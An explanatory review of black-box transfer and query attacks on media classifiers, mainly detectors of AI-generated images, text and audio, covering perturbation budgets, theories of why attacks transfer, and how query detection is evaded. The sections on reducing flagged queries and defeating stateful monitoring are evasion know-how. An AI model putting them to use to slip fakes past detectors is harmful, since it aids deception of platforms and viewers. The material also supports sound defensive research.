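# Black-box transferable attacks on media classifiers and what defences cost in accuracy

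## What media classifiers do and how attacks on them are measured

A media classifier is a program that sorts images, videos, sound recordings or text into categories. One kind, the detector, scores how likely a piece of media is to be machine-made and flags it when the score is high enough. Someone who wants a fake to pass as authentic can alter it slightly so that the detector misses it, even without access to the detector. The attacker can work out the alteration on a classifier they own, and it may transfer, meaning that it also fools the detector in use. Engineers have several defences against such attacks, but a detector trained to resist altered fakes may classify unaltered media less accurately.

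### What the classifiers are for

Large platforms now act on detectors' output without waiting for a complaint. YouTube used to rely on creators to declare their use of generative tools. In May 2026, it announced that it would label a video automatically when its own systems found significant photorealistic AI use, according to Channels TV's *Youtube To Flag AI-Generated Content For Viewers* (2026). Creators can challenge the label. Text platforms took similar steps that summer. Black Enterprise's *YouTube, LinkedIn And Substack Crack Down On AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a Substack tool that estimates whether a person wrote a post, and a campaign by LinkedIn against what it classes as "AI slop", views of which fell by 40% in several weeks. Detectors of synthetic speech are used in a similar way wherever a voice serves as proof of identity.

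Other media classifiers do jobs unrelated to AI generation. Moderation systems score uploads for nudity, violence or spam, and copyright systems compare uploads with works that rightsholders have registered. YouTube's Content ID processed 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025 (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*), and YouTube says that more than 99% of claims in the second half of 2023 were automated. An uploader who distorts a film until it no longer matches the original is attacking a classifier, much as someone who disguises a deepfake is. However, most published evidence on how attacks transfer between media classifiers comes from detectors of AI-generated content.

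Watermark readers such as Google's SynthID Detector look for an invisible signal that a cooperating generator put into the file, so they don't need to judge whether the content looks synthetic. However, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found five apparently genuine photographs of political life that SynthID Detector classed as made or edited with AI. Google then changed the tool's verdict on them to "Unsure".

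### From a score to a decision

Mathematically, a detector is a function f that maps an input x to a number between 0 and 1, together with a threshold τ. The detector flags x if f(x) is at or above τ and passes it otherwise. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), a paper on detecting generated images, uses this setup.

The score is often unreliable as a probability, and there is no particular reason to set the threshold at 0.5. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *DACTYL* (2025), a collection of machine-written texts for testing detectors, gives two examples. A company filtering machine-written text out of the training data for its next language model can set a low threshold, since discarding some human writing too does little harm. A plagiarism checker needs a high threshold, because every false positive means a student is wrongly accused.

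### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Take a fake x that the detector catches. The attacker looks for a change d, with one entry for every pixel value, such that

f(x + d) < τ, and no entry of d exceeds ε in either direction.

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed. The altered image must also remain a valid image, with every value between black and full brightness. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses a budget of 8/255, which lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range. This is a very small change to any one pixel, but a one-megapixel colour photograph has three million such values, and all of them may change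 at once.

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can compute its gradient, which shows the direction in which a small change to each value lowers the score. Trial and error would fail because there are three million values. The attacker changes all the values slightly in those directions, reduces any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. To push an authentic photograph over the threshold, the attacker follows the same procedure with the sign reversed.

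The attacks by Mamede and colleagues lower the margin logit f(x) − logit τ rather than the raw score f(x), where τ is the detector's threshold and logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The margin is zero at the threshold, positive for a flagged image and negative for one that passes, which makes detectors with different thresholds comparable. The logit also stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a very confident detector's raw score is so flat that its gradient is of little use.

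A limit per pixel suits images because pixel values are continuous and people overlook small shifts in them. For sound, researchers can cap the change to each sample of the waveform, or keep the added noise a certain number of decibels below the signal, and then check whether listeners notice. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides video attacks into sparse attacks, which alter a few frames, and dense attacks, which alter all of them.

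Limits on an attacker's changes are harder to define for text than for images. A word can't be changed by 3%, so the attacker has to substitute whole words while preserving the meaning, which a single substitution can reverse. One alternative to the pixel budget is to limit the share of the text that changes. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) tested detectors at six replacement rates between 5% and 50%. This kind of limit doesn't work for a full paraphrase, where nearly every word may differ, so the only remaining constraint is a judgement that the new text still means the same and reads well. Similarly, an attacker can run a fake image through a second generative model that redraws it, changing many pixels by more than 8/255 while the picture looks the same to a viewer.

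### Three attackers

What an attacker can do depends on what the attacker knows about the target, the classifier finally attacked.

A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients. Attackers seldom have this access to a commercial detector, but researchers study the white-box setting because it shows how the detector performs in the worst case. NIST also counts knowledge of any defence as part of this setting. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is an adaptive attack.

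A black-box attacker with query access cannot see the model's weights or gradients but can submit files and see the classifier's output. If the output includes a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different versions of a file and comparing the scores. If the output is only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary between flagged and passed inputs. NIST notes that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An operator could notice a thousand near-identical uploads from one account.

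In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate, a classifier whose weights the attacker has, and sends the result unchanged to the target without querying it first. This works when the two classifiers have learned similar weaknesses. Some attackers do query the target first, to train the surrogate to imitate it. NIST uses the term "gray-box" for attackers with partial knowledge of the target, such as its architecture but not its weights.

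*RAID* (2025), which introduces a set of adversarial images for testing detectors, argues that a detector that fails against strong transferred attacks is unlikely to withstand a white-box attacker, who knows more about it. Surviving a transferred attack does not show that a detector would withstand a white-box one, because the attack may have failed only because the surrogate was a poor match.

### How researchers score detectors

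Nearly every published figure is based on two rates. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of authentic media that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise both rates and never reduces either. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold.

AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random authentic item, an interpretation *WaveDetect* (2026) gives alongside the integral. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and guessing has 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank authentic items above fakes. The equal error rate (EER) comes from the same curve. It is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of authentic items it wrongly flags, so lower is better.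 Research on speech relies heavily on EER.

Neither number depends on the threshold the operator has set, so both can be badly misleading. Suppose a developer retrains a detector and scores the same ten items before and after.

| Item | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fake 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Fake 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Fake 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Fake 4 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
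| Fake 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Authentic 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Authentic 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Authentic 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Authentic 4 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Authentic 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With five fakes and five authentic items, there are 25 ways to pair a fake with an authentic item. Before retraining, the fake has the higher score in 21 pairs, so the AUC is 0.84. After retraining, it has the higher score in all 25, so the AUC is 1. The equal error rate also falls from 20% to zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches four of the five fakes before retraining and only one afterwards, with no authentic items flagged in either case.

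The retrained detector ranks the items very well, but its threshold is in the wrong place. With a threshold of 0.27, it would make no mistakes. To find that threshold, the operator needs scores for a representative sample of the media the detector will process. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a detector called LASTED when they tested it on the hardest images in *REALIS*, their collection of 1.43 million authentic and generated images. LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the fakes at a threshold of 0.5, because it scored nearly all the images, fake or authentic, below 0.5.

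To measure detection at 1% false positives, the tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of authentic media, then counts the fakes it catches. This holds constant the error that operators care about. The result often looks much worse than AUC, which averages over every false-positive rate, including rates too high to be acceptable in practice. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a text detector with an AUC of 0.89 that caught fewer than 20% of machine-written texts at this setting on one task. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a system that caught 99.9% of fakes on an established image benchmark caught 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos on material from the wild, again at 1% false positives. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (2025) also uses a stricter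 rate of 0.1%. Measuring at such low rates requires a large authentic sample, since 1% of a hundred photographs is a single photograph.

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, which is the share of fakes caught before the attack that the target detector misses after it. If a detector catches 80 fakes out of 100 and an attack gets 60 of those 80 past it, the attack success rate is 75%. The 20 fakes it missed from the start don't count, so the rate separates the harm done by the attack from the detector's existing weakness. A low rate therefore doesn't show that a detector is good. A useless detector that catches only 10 fakes out of 100, and misses 5 of those 10 under attack, has a rate of only 50%.

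The choice of surrogate affects the measured success rate just as much. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces and attacked each of them with two procedures. Both procedures succeeded more than 99% of the time as white-box attacks. When the attacks were transferred from the other detectors, their success rates averaged 7% and 20% across all surrogates. But when the researchers counted a fake as successful if any surrogate, with either procedure, produced a version that got through, the average rose to 96%. That figure is an upper limit for an attacker who gets no feedback from the target, because they can't know which version to send. The 7% and 20% averages, however, include many surrogates that a competent attacker would never pick. A transfer success rate therefore means very little without an account of how the surrogate was chosen.

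### Two meanings of "accuracy on real data"

Clean data is media, authentic or machine-made, that nobody has altered to fool a classifier. When a paper on defences reports a loss of accuracy on "real data", it may mean a drop in the share of all clean items, including fakes, that the detector classifies correctly. A photographer or student would probably take the phrase to refer only to how often the detector mistakenly flags authentic media.

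The same loss of accuracy can have different effects on the false positive rate. On a test set of 500 authentic items and 500 clean fakes, a defence that lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% causes 50 extra mistakes. If all of them are missed fakes, people who post authentic work notice no change. If all of them are false positives, the share of authentic media that the detector flags rises by ten percentage points. The practical effect of a given rate also depends on how common fakes are among incoming files.

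This kind of error can affect people who have barely edited their files. In Tampa Bay 28's *Instagram flags wildlife photos as AI fake content, raising concerns for conservationists*, a wildlife biologist says Instagram labelled a photograph of a rock wren "likely made with AI" when the only edit was a crop. VICE's *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* reports that electronic tracks, including some from the 1980s, get the most false positives in music.

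A detector's false-positive rate also depends on the images used to set its threshold. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran eleven published detectors and their own variant of one of them on smartphone photographs from the web. They set each detector's threshold at its equal-error point, first on images from an older type of generator and then on a current mixture. UnivFD, one of the better-known detectors, flagged 0.2% of the photographs with the old threshold and 39.1% with the new one. With the old threshold, though, it caught practically none of the modern fakes.

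### Failing without an attack

A detector can also miss fakes that haven't been altered to evade it, because they come from a generator or setting unlike its training data. This fault is common and is separate from weakness under attack. Among the detectors that Mamede and colleagues trained on a single type of face manipulation, the average AUC on clean fakes of that type was 0.931. Across all 60 detectors, the average was 0.753 on a mixture of four types, and 0.626 when the underlying faces also came from another dataset.

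Published detectors show the same thing on a larger scale. Von Stryk and Keuper tested eleven published methods, ten of which had an AUC of 0.94 or more in their original papers. On the current mixture, none of the twelve detectors exceeded an AUC of 0.624, and five were below 0.5. At a 1% false positive rate, the best detector caught 3.8% of the fakes. New generators may not account for all of this drop, because the mixture also includes images that have been compressed or otherwise processed.

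The novelty of a generator only partly explains why detectors fail. Gushchin and colleagues found that detectors trained on their collection did about as well on unfamiliar generators as on familiar ones in the validation set, with average AUCs of 0.870 and 0.864. The detectors did worse on harder material, which combined better generators with authentic images chosen to resemble the fakes closely. Their average detection rate at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 72.1% to 44.7%, with no attacker involved. Fresh training data may close a gap like that and still leave the detector vulnerable to adversarial examples, while a defence against adversarial examples doesn't in itself help a detector recognise the next generator's output.

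## Why an attack built on one classifier fools another

Two classifiers trained for the same task tend to react to the same small changes in their input, so an attack built on a surrogate often works on the target too. Researchers have known this since 2013, and they can estimate roughly how much of an attack will transfer if they have both models. They don't agree on why separately trained models share weaknesses. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and everyday objects, the field's standard test cases, rather than from detectors of machine-made media.

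### The discovery

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and reported the first transfers. To test whether the exact change that fools a network is an accident of that network's training, the researchers split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each half. For each digit in a separate test set, they searched for the smallest change that made the first network misread it. The altered digits fooled the second network only 5.9% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the changes from a typical size of 0.06 of the brightness range to 0.1, the second network misread 43% of the digits. Random noise of that size caused errors in less than 3% of cases.

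Another network, with different layer sizes but trained on the same half of the data as the first, misclassified 98% of the enlarged examples. Sharing training data made the attack far more effective, but the attack still had some effect without it.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets spread densely among normal images, much as the rational numbers are among the reals. That could explain why nearly every image has an adversarial example close by. It explains transfer much less well, since there is no obvious reason why two networks trained on different data would have pockets in the same places.

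### Small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised this objection and proposed a simpler cause. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker moves each of n values by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The total then rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the combined effect grows with the number of pixels.

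Neural networks aren't linear, but engineers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that the arithmetic of linear models should therefore hold approximately for small changes to a network's input. They used this idea to develop the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every input value up or down by ε, depending on the gradient's sign. On handwritten digits, with a fairly large ε of a quarter of the brightness range, FGSM raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

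On this view, adversarial examples fill broad regions, so the attacker only has to move far enough in a direction that overlaps with the target's gradient. Two models also tend to have similar gradients, because training on different samples of the same kind of data produces similar weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a later overview, illustrates this with two linear classifiers trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s. Their weights look alike, so the same changes fool both.

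Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether near-linear behaviour explains transfer by checking whether different models make the same mistakes. They built adversarial digits on a deep network and ran them through a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only to inputs close to stored examples. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Near-linear behaviour therefore seems to explain a large part of transfer, but probably not all of it, as the researchers acknowledged.

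### Estimating how much of an attack carries over

The linear view also gives a formula for the effect of a transferred attack on a detector. Let z(x) be the target's score on the logit scale, and let gᵢ be its slope for input value i, meaning how fast z rises as that value rises. For a small change d,

z(x + d) ≈ z(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ.

The attacker doesn't know g. What they have is the surrogate's gradient, h, and FGSM tells them to step against its sign, so that dᵢ = −ε·sign(hᵢ). Substituting this into the first formula gives

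fall in z ≈ ε × (s₁|g₁| + s₂|g₂| + … + sₙ|gₙ|),

where sᵢ is +1 if the two gradients have the same sign at value i, and −1 if they have opposite signs. Every agreement lowers the target's score and every disagreement raises it. If all the target's gradient entries have the same size c, and the signs agree for a share p of them, the formula simplifies to

fall in z ≈ ε·n·c·(2p − 1).

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values. The table shows the formula's results for a fake of this size that the target scored at 0.90 before the attack, with ε = 8/255 and c = 0.001.

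| Share of signs that agree | Fall in z | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.7 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 40% | −0.94 | 0.96 |

Agreement on 60% of the signs, compared with 50% by chance, is enough to push any fake scored between 0.50 and 0.72 below a threshold of 0.5. If fewer than half the signs agree, the attack makes the fake easier to catch. Under the same formula, random noise has little effect because its signs match the target's about half the time, so the effects nearly cancel. With these numbers, noise typically shifts the score by about 0.01 in either direction.

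Real gradient entries differ in size, so agreement on the large ones matters most. The gradient also changes as the image moves away from its starting point, so the estimate is less reliable for bigger steps.

### Aligned gradients

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the corresponding result for an attacker with a limit on the overall length of the change rather than on each pixel. The transferred attack's effect equals that of a white-box attack multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If all gradient entries have the same size and a fraction p of them agree in sign, the cosine equals 2p − 1, so 60% agreement gives a cosine of 0.2, or a fifth of the white-box effect.

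They identify two other influences on transfer. One is the size of the target's gradient, because a target whose score changes steeply is easier to fool with any surrogate. The other is the surrogate's stability. If retraining it on a fresh sample would change its errors a lot, an attack is likely to exploit accidents of the original training run.

The researchers tested six kinds of classifier, each in a simpler and a more complex version, on handwritten 8s and 9s. Surrogates and targets learned from separate sets of 5,900 images. The more closely a surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Attacks built on simpler surrogates generally transferred better, even when those surrogates learned from only a fifth of the surrogate data. Experiments on Android malware, with a limit on how many features the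 attacker could add, confirmed the main findings.

Computing the alignment requires the target's gradient, so an attacker facing a closed detector can't use alignment to pick a surrogate. It is mostly useful to researchers who have both models and want to explain a result.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Even if the gradient is the most effective direction, others may work too. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions could fool a model. If a direction needs only a tenth of the gradient's effect to succeed, up to 100 perpendicular directions can work, provided the input has at least 100 values.

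For two simple networks trained on handwritten digits, the researchers found an average of 44 such directions per image that fooled the surrogate, 25 of which also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, a design more typical of image classifiers, only 15 directions fooled the surrogate and about 2 of those also fooled the target. Random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

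Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far a digit has to move before each model changes its answer. For most pairs of models, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than the digit was to either one. An attack that goes well past the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too. This is probably why the enlarged changes in the 2013 experiment transferred so much better than the smallest ones.

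Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples, didn't move the target's boundary far enough to prevent transfer. It widened the average gap between the surrogate's boundary and the target's from 0.32 to 0.63. Since the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the input, the attacker had to move the input about 2.3 in total, which was within the budget of 5.

An attack on one classifier can fail on another that relies on different cues, even if both are accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then added a hidden cue to the images by giving two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear classifier can't use this cue, but the quadratic one came to depend on it. Both models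 were still easy to fool, but an attack on one no longer worked on the other.

### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many of the cues classifiers share are real patterns in the data that people can't see. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·φ(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. For example, a faint pixel pattern left by an image generator would be non-robust if an attacker could reverse it with an allowed change.

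To show that such features exist, the researchers altered training images slightly so that a standard classifier put them in a wrong class, and then relabelled them with that class. A picture of a dog might carry the label "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new classifier on only these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on normal ones. It classified 63.3% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Random guessing would get 10% right, and a classifier trained on the original images got 95.3%.

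In that version, the researchers chose the wrong class at random. In a harder version, they chose it by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat, so the visible content of the images consistently pointed to a wrong answer. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, so the small changes must have contained information that also holds for normal images.

If models share non-robust features because they learn from similar data, attacks on those features should transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, which they had made using a network called ResNet-50. The better a design learned from these images, the more often attacks built on ResNet-50 fooled ordinary classifiers of that design. Five designs is a small sample, but another result they cite supports the same conclusion. Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer,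 and could not train a good classifier on them.

Nakkiran's examples also show that non-robust features can't be the only source of adversarial examples, and Ilyas and colleagues accept this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and disputes that these non-robust patterns are real, useful features. Either way, the patterns helped the classifiers in these experiments label clean data, so removing them can reduce accuracy.

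### What strengthens transfer

A surrogate's gradient contains some directions that are shared with other models and some that are specific to the surrogate. Many techniques for improving transfer try to average out the surrogate-specific directions.

The most direct way to make an attack transfer better is to attack several surrogates at once by lowering their average score. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part and a private part of equal length, and all these parts are perpendicular. The gradient of a single surrogate then has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the target's. Averaging four surrogates' gradients raises this to 0.63. Adding more surrogates can't raise it above 0.71, because the target's gradient has a private part that no surrogate shares.

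In practice, surrogates often share quirks too, and averaging won't remove those. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) therefore builds its set of surrogates by repeatedly adding the model whose gradients are least like those of the models already chosen. Adding near-copies strengthens an attack only slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks that differed only in random choices, such as their starting weights, and combined their outputs. An attack on all twelve gave the combination an error rate of 91.1%, compared with 87.9% for an attack on a single member.

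Attackers can also take many small FGSM steps instead of one, a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD). This makes the attack much stronger against the surrogate but can also fit the attack too closely to that model. Momentum reduces this problem by making each step follow a running total of past gradients, so recurring directions build up and those that flip back and forth cancel out.

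Expectation over transformation applies a random transformation T, such as a small rotation, shift or resize, before each gradient calculation. The attacker looks for the change d that minimises

the average over T of L(T(x + d)),

where L is a loss that falls as the surrogate's score for the fake falls. The resulting change has to work on many slightly different versions of the image, so it is more likely to survive whatever processing the target applies. Of the two procedures that Mamede and colleagues ran on their 60 detectors, the one that transferred better used this technique.

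Random transformations don't always help an attack transfer. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) tested random resizing and padding on ImageNet photographs against four target classifiers. With an ordinary surrogate, the transformations raised the share of images that the targets misclassified from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained surrogate, the share fell from 76.0% to 65.7%. Jiang and Chen suggest as a possible explanation that resizing pushes the gradient slightly off course for every surrogate, which is worthwhile only if the gradient is noisy enough to benefit from averaging. A tester who leaves the transformations on with an adversarially trained surrogate will underestimate the attack and therefore overrate the defence.

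Other methods work on an image's frequencies. An image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness down to fine grain. Some attacks randomly alter the strengths of these waves at each step, so that the result depends less on the frequencies one surrogate uses. An attacker can also concentrate the change in the broader waves, which survive shrinking and compression better than fine grain.

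A universal perturbation is a single change that works on many inputs. The attacker minimises the classifier's average score over a batch of fakes, which favours weaknesses that don't depend on the details of one image. The attacker can then add the perturbation to each new fake with almost no extra computation. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) notes that such perturbations can work across several models as well as several inputs.

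Tramèr and colleagues fooled two digit classifiers without using a surrogate. They shifted images of 3s and 7s towards the other class using the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The accuracy of a simple neural network fell from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. People could still read the digits easily, although some images showed faint traces of the other digit.

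### What recent work supports

Research from 2025 and 2026 largely supports the idea that transfer depends on how similar the models are. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) provides unusually direct evidence because it changes the similarity instead of just measuring it. The method trains a surrogate to produce internal features more like those of a second model. In the examples shown, attacks fooled the second model only when they were built on the adjusted surrogate.

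An attack seems to transfer between classifiers when they respond to inputs in similar ways, even if their internal workings differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that compute exactly the same function in different ways. Any change to the input must affect both equally, but a change to one network's internal values usually won't have the same effect when applied to the other's. If the internal values have 512 dimensions and one network's are a random rotation of the other's, the typical effect on the second network is about 3.5% of the effect on the first, and it is as likely to hinder the attack as to help it.

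They then trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the input worked nearly as well on new classifiers as on the ones they were built on, while attacks on internal layers mostly failed to transfer. Building an attack on up to seven classifiers instead of one made no clear difference, perhaps because attacks built on one already transferred so well.

An attack can transfer between models with different designs. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that attacks built on neural networks also transfer to classifiers that use features designed by hand. However, the paper cites earlier work that found strong transfer within a family of designs and weak transfer between families.

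Adversarially trained surrogates are harder to fit into the older theories. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found, as Jiang and Chen did, that attacks built on them transfer better than attacks built on ordinary models. The paper's explanation is that adversarially trained models respond to broad, meaningful parts of an image, which other models also use, while ordinary models often depend on small local details. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of robust models align better with one another than with those of ordinary models, even across very different designs.

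Non-robust features alone would not predict that attacks built on an adversarially trained model transfer well. Adversarial training discourages the model from using those features, so attacks built on it should transfer less well. One possible explanation is that a feature can withstand the small changes used in training but still be disrupted by larger ones. If so, attacks can also transfer through features that people would recognise.

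Gradient alignment is also an imperfect predictor of transfer. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) compared attacks on radar-signal classifiers and found that the attack whose gradients best matched those of the targets transferred less well than a competing method. The paper suggests that the better-aligned attack had found narrow regions where the models' errors happened to overlap, so a slight shift would make it fail.

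*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found no significant correlation between alignment and damage in a small test on power-grid data. This is weak evidence against the theory because the researchers later concluded that a poorly fitted surrogate had caused the pattern they were trying to explain.

Part of the problem may be how researchers measure alignment. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that the usual cosine similarity counts every pixel, even though robust models effectively ignore many of them. It proposes looking at which pixels an attacker can use.

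Gorton and Lewis (2025) set out a newer theory of why models are vulnerable at all in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. It starts from the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, and the overlaps add up to a large false signal for another feature. In small artificial networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 neurons, more overlap made them easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly.

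Gorton and Lewis believe superposition could explain transfer too, but their experiments measure how vulnerable a model is to direct attack. They also say the field has no consensus on the basic mechanism. Superposition may be compatible with both the linear view and non-robust features, since overlapping features could be why small changes add up.

These explanations don't let an attacker, or the operator of a detector, predict how well a particular attack will transfer to a model whose gradients they can't see. It is also unclear which shared cues matter most in detectors of machine-made media. Mamede and colleagues found that attacks transferred more between detectors that shared a design or training data, but they did not measure gradients, so their results fit several of these explanations.

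## What makes black-box attacks practical

Query attacks are usually more powerful than transfer attacks, but they work only while the detector keeps returning outputs, and the operator may notice the queries. Transfer attacks don't require any output from the detector, but the attacker has to find a surrogate model that resembles it closely enough.

### What query attacks cost

One early attack that relied on labels alone needed more than 100,000 queries to find a small change reliably. Later methods need far fewer. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) tested several of them on a classifier of everyday photographs. One attack needed 328 queries per image to bring the median change down to 8/255, and another needed 3,591.

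They argue that the total is a poor measure of cost when a classifier exists to catch unwanted material. An upload that passes costs the attacker almost nothing, while one that the classifier flags may get the account suspended. They therefore count

cost = c × (all queries) + C × (flagged queries),

where C is much larger than c. In every attack they tested, the classifier flagged about half the queries or more, including 244 of the 328.

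Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries in total. Most of these attacks repeatedly search the line between two images for the point where the classifier's output changes. If the attacker divides the line into 1,000 steps, a binary search finds that point in about ten queries, roughly half of them flagged. Moving one step at a time from the unflagged side causes only one flagged query but may take 1,000 queries. Large jumps followed by small steps cause two flagged queries and take at most about 63 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt the more efficient attack around the one-step-at-a-time search, with a rule for stopping early. It reached 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as before, but made two to three times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports a more extreme trade-off, with one such attack making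 around a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones.

Commercial services can be harder to attack than laboratory models. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of explicit images, the median change was still 32/255, large enough to see, after 79 flagged queries. They think this is because the service accepts only ordinary image files with 256 brightness levels, so the attacker can't test finer changes.

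An alteration that works when the attacker queries a classifier directly may also fail once a platform compresses the upload. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) altered images with four query attacks and then applied JPEG compression. Depending on the attack, only 1% to 19% of the images kept nearly all their effect.

### Hiding scores and noticing queries

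Panebianco and colleagues point out that commercial vision services often return confidence scores, which make query attacks more efficient than labels alone do. An operator can withhold or distort the scores.

Distorting a classifier's scores can mislead attackers who trust those scores. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested an earlier defence that leaves the label unchanged but alters the score, so that an attacker who follows decreases in the score often moves in the wrong direction. Under an ordinary query attack, the defended classifier kept an accuracy of 61.7%. When the researchers had the attack reverse direction whenever it stopped making progress, accuracy fell to 41.5%. Their own defence makes the score jump about so that neither direction is reliable. It does not protect against attacks that use only labels, because it leaves the labels unchanged.

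Operators can also look for query attacks, which send many near-copies of one file. Monitoring systems usually compare short fingerprints of the files, because comparing the files themselves would take too long. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) showed in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* that an attacker can make near-copies whose fingerprints don't match. Their system adds secret randomness to the fingerprints. To distinguish an attack from similar frames sent by a security camera, it also checks how the classifier's scores change over time, since each query in an attack depends on earlier answers.

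In their tests, this system detected up to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system. Even 6% is a lot for a service whose users are nearly all innocent. If one sequence of queries in 10,000 came from an attacker, the system would at that rate flag about 600 innocent sequences for each attack it caught. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, which defeats any system that monitors each account separately.

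### Surrogates trained from a service's answers

An attacker can use queries to train a surrogate instead of using them to alter one fake. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that this works even when the service returns only labels. Their first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online machine-learning service.

In one version, the researchers wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and had the service label them. They trained a small network on the labelled digits, then shifted each image slightly in the direction that most affected the network's output for its label. The service labelled the shifted images too, which showed how its answers varied around each digit. The researchers repeated this six times, doubling the collection each time to reach 6,400 images.

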